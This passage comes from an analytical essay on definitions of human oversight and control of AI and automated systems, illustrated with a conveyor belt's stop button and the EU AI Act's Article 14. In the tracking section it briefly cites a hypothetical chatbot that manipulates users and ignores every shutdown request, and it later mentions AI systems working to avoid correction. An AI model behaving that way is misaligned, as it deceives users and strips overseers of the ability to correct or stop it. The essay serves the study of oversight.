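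People can also notice a problem without understanding it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) describes a hiring tool that scores video interviews by applicants' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores. By moving the pass mark, the employer can get a shortlist of any length from any batch of applicants (ties aside), so the length of the shortlist is controllable in the engineer's sense. Suppose the employer notices that very few applicants with a foreign accent pass. A lower pass mark would let more people through, but the tool would still rank these applicants last. To correct that, the employer needs to know what affects the scores.

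An operator who earns a bonus for every pallet shipped might see the conveyor belt tearing boxes, know exactly why, and leave it running until the end of the shift. On the conditional analysis, the operator was able to stop the belt, because it would have stopped if the operator had tried, but this was not effective oversight. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes epistemic access as knowing enough about the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The employer with the hiring tool lacked this knowledge. An operator who has a seizure lacks self-control, and the one chasing a bonus lacks only fitting intentions.

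An overseer who has all four can still be too slow to intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that a car's automatic emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct. If pressing the accelerator overrides the brake, McCarthy and Hayes's definition implies that the driver can prevent the braking. Once we cut the driver's output lines, the definition lets us send any signal at any moment, including a press of the accelerator before the driver could have seen a reason for it. Wiener's worry about fast machines therefore applies even when some signal would stop the machine's action.

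A last example is a benefits office whose software suspends payments when it detects signs of fraud. Head office reviews the results every Friday and can switch the software off. Whatever head office might want from the software, head office would do at least as well with it on as off, so the software is non-obstructive for head office. On Monday a caseworker sees that the software has suspended a pensioner's payments over a misspelt name. The caseworker knows what went wrong and how to fix it, but has no authority to do so.

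The table shows which steps each definition guarantees. A "known plan", also called a uniform strategy, is a single plan that works by a deadline in every situation the operators cannot rule out.

| Definition | Notice | Understand | Decide | Act in time | Authority and means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability by intervention | No | No | No | No | Means only |
| Conditional analysis | No | No | No | Only if the goal includes a deadline | Means only |
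| Known plan | No | How to act, but not when | No | Yes | Authority only if "open to them" includes permission |
| Controllability | No | No | No | Only if there is a limit on steps | Means, perhaps in someone else's hands |
| Obedience | No | No | No | No | Means, once a request arrives |
| Vigilance | No | In effect, for what people can see | Yes | No | A way to make the request |
| Non-obstruction, for a limited set of aims | No | No | No | No | No |

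None of the definitions guarantees that anyone notices anything. Vigilance comes closest, but it covers only the information people already have. Non-obstruction has "no" in every column because it requires only that people end up no worse off than they would with the system off, so any step may be missing.

### Holding the mechanism fixed

In the debate over autonomous weapons, diplomats and campaigners began to call for "meaningful human control", by which they meant that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. The phrase became popular before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built one from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

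Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain why people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided. In a typical example, someone has put a device in a voter's brain that will make her vote for candidate A if she starts to lean towards B. She votes for A of her own accord, so the device never intervenes. She seems responsible for her vote, although she would have voted for A whatever reasons anyone gave her.

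The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that Fischer and Ravizza's solution was to test the mechanism that produced the action, not the whole person. In the voter's case, this is her ordinary deliberation, without the device. We hold that mechanism fixed, vary the reasons, and see whether it would have led her to act differently. She has guidance control if the mechanism is her own and responds to reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. The pattern matters because someone who accepts one reason as sufficient should also accept a stronger one. A mechanism that comes from brainwashing or manipulation does not count as her own.

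For a deterministic system y = f(x, s), the same test means keeping f and the settings s fixed and varying the part of the input x that carries the reasons. A sleeve caught in the belt is a sufficient reason to stop it. In standard mode, an operator who sees the sleeve and presses stop will stop the belt at normal load, but at high load the belt will keep running without the code. Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to act on a sufficient reason in only some possible cases, because that is enough to show that it has the capacity to do so. This standard may be reasonable for deciding whether to blame a person, but it is much too weak for a stop button.

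There is also some room for argument about what counts as the same mechanism. If it includes standard mode, the belt ignores the sleeve on busy days. If it includes the whole plant, with a manager who would have chosen strict mode after a warning, it may not. (Critics of Fischer and Ravizza have proposed testing the powers of agents instead of mechanisms.)

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. They borrowed the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which someone who knows that it is raining would believe this if it were raining and would not believe it if it weren't.

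Their example is a program that learns to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gets every photo right, but only because the wolves in its photos usually stand in snow and the huskies don't. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf, because it relies on the snow rather than the animal.

Tracking is therefore a counterfactual condition, like obedience. To test for tracking, we set the relevant reasons R to a wide range of values, do(R = r), and check whether the system's behavior suits each one. To test for obedience, we set the request, do(H = 0), and check whether the system shuts down. A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask. It always ends up doing what they really want, so it tracks their wishes about the conversation, but it ignores every request to shut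 down. Whether it tracks their *moral* reasons depends on whether their objection to being manipulated counts as a relevant reason.

The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant, or which ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral choice people have to make beforehand. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what the commander intended, the commander is in control and is to blame.

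Designers can therefore improve tracking without changing the system, by limiting the conditions it faces. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly could use a separate lane with no cyclists. Similarly, if a plant never loaded its belt above normal, its stop button would always work, even in standard mode.

The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver who is in no state to avoid an accident, but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

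Tracing adds a requirement about people, which counterfactuals about the system cannot establish. Suppose two plants have identical belts. In one, the engineer who installed the belt understands it and accepts responsibility for it. The other bought its belt second-hand without a manual, and nobody there or anywhere else still knows how it works. The belts would respond the same way to every input, but only the first plant meets the tracing condition.

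The same person must also have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the tracing requirement, because each person has only one kind of understanding. The same could easily happen with the belt. Its programmer might know that pressing stop isn't enough at high load but regard stopping the belt as the operators' job. The operators might accept that job but believe, after 40 successful stops, that the button always works.

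Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just that there is someone to blame. But the condition requires only understanding, so an engineer could fully meet it while unavailable to intervene.

### Matching responsibility to ability

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could use. They propose four properties:

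- **A moral operating domain.** The designers state explicitly in which situations the system may operate, with moral limits as well as technical ones, and the system stays within them.
- **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI have pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits that fit together.
- **Ability and authority.** The relevant people are able and allowed to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
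- **Links to human decisions.** People who make morally significant decisions about the system know that they are responsible for them, and anyone can work back from an outcome to the decisions that led to it.

The property concerning ability and authority can be written as an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for what they have no authority to do, or have authority over what they are unable to do. Ability includes having enough time to act. A driver whose car warns of a danger at the last second has final authority but almost no ability to respond. A manager who only signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations is in a similar position, because final authority means little without real involvement in the assessment.

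Operators of the belt on a busy day in standard mode also violate the inequality. They have the responsibility and the authority to stop the belt, but they lack the ability because they don't have the code. The plant could fix this by giving them the code. It could also satisfy the inequality by declaring that stopping the belt on busy days is no longer their responsibility, but that would leave the belt running. So somebody has to match each person's responsibility to their ability and also check that every important task is still someone's responsibility.

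### Losing control to nobody

All these accounts concern control over a system. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, but they think people ultimately care about something other than control over a system. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

They list four aspects of control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop needs enough variety, in Ashby's sense, to deal with whatever interferes with those goals. Finally, the goals of an organisation's parts must fit well enough with each other and with the goals of the whole. If a sales team promises delivery within a day while a warehouse team saves money by shipping once a week, both may achieve their own goals but prevent the company from achieving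 its goal.

On this view, people can lose control without an AI system gaining any. Chin and colleagues mention courts and research journals swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and papers. Each AI system may be doing exactly what its user requested, yet the courts and journals can no longer do their job. They also discuss people who lose skills after relying on AI, and organisations that cut staff in the mistaken belief that AI could replace them. A warehouse that has dismissed everyone who could pack by hand may be unable to keep packing orders if it stops its AI system, even if the stop button works perfectly.

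The more common view is that loss of control means failing to constrain the AI. Chin and colleagues quote Somani and colleagues (2025), who define it as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition has the advantage of covering a single problem. A court swamped by AI-generated fake documents would need much the same remedies as one swamped by human forgeries, such as more staff and better checks on evidence. Those remedies would do little against a capable system that was working to avoid correction, and such a system may also resist attempts to regain control.

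The narrower definition seems more useful to operators of a particular system because it specifies what to test. But the warehouse example shows that operators can lose the practical use of a control that still passes every test. Chin and colleagues' point that control exists at different levels helps explain this. A company can keep full control of all its belts and still fail to deliver anything, or lose control of one belt and deliver on time with another.

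### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a legal standard for oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
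- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The stop button is Article 14's closest equivalent to obedience, and the safe state resembles Carey and Everitt's caution, since both are meant to keep a shutdown from doing harm. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and interpret its output, which the formal definitions largely leave out. Overseers must also be able to override a single output, which shutdown alone doesn't allow. If the benefits software were subject to Article 14, its overseers would need a way to restore the pensioner's payments without switching off the whole system.

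In other respects Article 14 is weaker than the definitions. It requires that people be *enabled* to intervene, whereas vigilance requires that they intervene when they should. It sets no deadline or failure rate and doesn't define "effectively". Typing 7391 and pressing stop is arguably a "similar procedure", so even the belt in standard mode would pass if the operators knew the code and when they needed it. Operators who are aware of automation bias, as Article 14 intends, may also still be subject to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

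Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU set these dates in amendments adopted in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the EU delayed these rules because technical standards and the national bodies needed to assess compliance were running late.

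The amendments also changed the rules for machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most high-risk requirements will now apply to AI in machinery through the EU's separate machinery regulation, which the Commission has to amend for this purpose. If the belt's simple controller counted as AI at all, its maker would have to look for those requirements in the machinery regulation.

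The maker would also have to determine whether the controller has a safety function. Under the amended rules, this depends on the provider's intended purpose, and automation or efficiency alone does not qualify. A controller intended only to keep boxes moving might therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even if it could keep running after someone pressed the stop button. Obedience depends only on what would happen after the button was pressed, whatever the maker intended.

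### Kinds of intervention

Shutdown is only one way to correct a system, and it often has serious downsides. Baum and Laux distinguish two roles for a person overseeing a system. A "human in the loop" is like a gate, since the process can produce no output without them. A "human on the loop" is like a switch, since the process runs by default but they can change or stop it. If a computer acts only after someone approves, that person is a gate, and the computer does nothing while they are asleep. If it acts unless someone vetoes within a minute, that person is a switch, and every action goes ahead while they are asleep.

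The belt's stop button is a switch. Article 14 adds a gate for remote biometric identification by requiring, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Neither a switch nor a gate guarantees good oversight. For example, an official can serve as a gate while approving everything without reading it.

Corrections can also come at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish overseers who watch and intervene as the system runs, those who review it periodically and change its later behavior, and those who set limits in advance. Whether a correction comes before the output takes effect matters more than how long it is delayed. A bank that holds loan decisions overnight can still correct each one in the morning, but someone who reviews last week's stock trades can affect only future trades. No driver can correct emergency braking as it happens,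 but a driver might be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux expect advance limits to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast or on too large a scale for anyone to watch. That seems right, though the limits help only with problems that somebody has foreseen or already seen.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives a more detailed list of what users might do. An intervention in this sense is a temporary exception, after which the automation resumes. The table illustrates the six kinds, partly with Herrmann's own examples:

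| Kind of intervention | Self-parking car | Alerts that a pump needs replacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause or reject | Wait while a group of children passes | Ignore the alert for now |
| Take over this case | Park by hand to stay off a tree's roots | Order a repair instead |
| Change a threshold or rule for this case | Make the car turn further from the tree | Tolerate larger pressure changes in this pump |
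| Explore | Try several distances and compare | Check whether the new threshold would have caught past failures |
| Set a rule for future cases | Use the larger distance tonight | Use the new threshold for one type of pump |
| Influence linked processes | Move one car, knowing that another must wait | Delay a replacement, knowing that it changes the parts order |

To choose well, users need to know why the system is doing what it does. If the car is about to roll over the roots, its camera may be dirty, or the car may detect the tree correctly but have no rule about roots. Cleaning the camera helps only in the first case. Herrmann therefore wants an interface that shows users the relevant parts of the process, suggests possible interventions, and makes them quick to start, finish and undo. The interface should also make it obvious when the automation has taken over again, so that nobody believes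 they are still in charge.

More options can also make it easier to decide whether to intervene. If the belt's only control is a full stop that halts production for an hour, operators may hesitate to use it when they hear an odd noise. They would probably be much readier to press a button that paused the belt for two minutes. But users who have to intervene all the time are doing the work the system was supposed to do, and Herrmann suggests reconfiguring or replacing the system in such cases.

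### Control divided between people

For most AI systems, no single person sets all the inputs and settings. With a language model, a developer trains the weights, a deployer writes the system prompt and connects the tools, and a user types the instructions. Suppose a shop's assistant keeps recommending an expensive loan because of a badly worded line in its system prompt. Customers see the problem but can't see the prompt. The shop could easily fix the line but doesn't read the conversations. The developer could make the model less pushy but doesn't know that the shop exists. None of them has both the knowledge and the access needed to correct the assistant, although they do as a group.

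The belt can show this exactly. Suppose it is a busy day in standard mode, and the plant has divided the work as follows:

| Person | What they can do | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Tell someone the code | Access to the console |
| Manager | Choose strict mode the night before | Access to the console during the day |
| Operator | Press stop and type a code | The code, and permission to change the mode |

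None of the three can reliably stop the belt alone. The maker and the operator can do it with a phone call. The manager and the operator can do it if the manager acts the night before. The maker and the manager can't do it without the operator to press the button. Whether "people" can stop the belt therefore depends on which group is meant and whether its members can reach each other in time.

Divided control makes responsibility harder to assign. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how blameworthy an action a is by comparing it with an alternative a′:

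δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

Suppose the bad outcome is that an operator without the code presses stop on a randomly chosen day and the belt keeps running. Its probability is 0.1 in standard mode and 0 in strict mode, so choosing standard mode has a blameworthiness of 0.1. Qi and colleagues then reduce this figure if the action saved money or effort. This reduction may be reasonable for grading essays, one of their case studies, but it is harder to defend when the belt could injure someone whose sleeve is caught in it.

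For a day already known to be busy, we can apply the same comparison to each person while holding the others' actions fixed. The belt would have stopped if the manager had chosen strict mode or if the maker had passed on the code. Either change alone would have been enough, so the difference is 1 for each of them. The operator who pressed stop was closest to the accident but could have done better only by a lucky guess, so the operator's difference is practically 0 and they get almost none of the blame. The figures add up to 2 because two people can each be fully to blame for something that either could have prevented.

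Qi and colleagues also consider AI systems that decide alone when confident and flag other decisions for a person. If the AI makes a mistake without flagging it, and the person would have avoided that mistake, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging. They do so even if the person would have made the same mistake, because they hold the AI to the standard of always considering whether to request help. Giving the AI a share seems wrong to me. A program can't apologise or pay compensation, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans have. The AI's share should go to the people who designed and deployed it.

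The operator's share of responsibility may also grow when we consider what they could have done earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airline pilot who relies on an automatic system to avoid collisions. The pilot has a duty to check before the flight whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the operator had both a chance and some reason to ask how the stop button behaves at high load, failing to ask was a mistake. After 40 successful stops they had little reason to ask, so most of the responsibility lies with the maker, who knew and could have told them.

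### Stopping the belt in time

Suppose a crate jams on a busy day in standard mode, and the boxes behind it will start to break ten minutes later. Operators check each part of the belt every four minutes, so they may take that long to notice. They need another minute to understand what has happened and a minute to decide what to do. In the worst case, that leaves four minutes to act before the boxes start to break.

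An operator who knows the code needs about three seconds. One who doesn't can try 80 codes in four minutes, which gives a 0.8% chance of finding the right one. If it takes six minutes to reach the maker by phone and get the code, the call comes too late. What operators need to know therefore depends on the time:

| By when | What they need to know |
| --- | --- |
| The evening before | Pressing stop may not be enough at high load in standard mode, and strict mode prevents this |
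| The start of the shift | Which mode the belt is in and, if it is standard, that the code is 7391 |
| Four minutes after the jam | A crate is stuck |
| Six minutes after the jam | Boxes will break if the belt keeps running, and stopping it is worth the cost |
| Just after pressing stop | Whether the belt has really stopped |

Operators who choose strict mode every night still need to notice the jam, because strict mode only makes the button work. An alarm that reported a jam immediately would save up to four minutes. Even operators who had never heard of the code could then understand the problem, decide to stop the belt and phone the maker, with nearly two minutes to spare.
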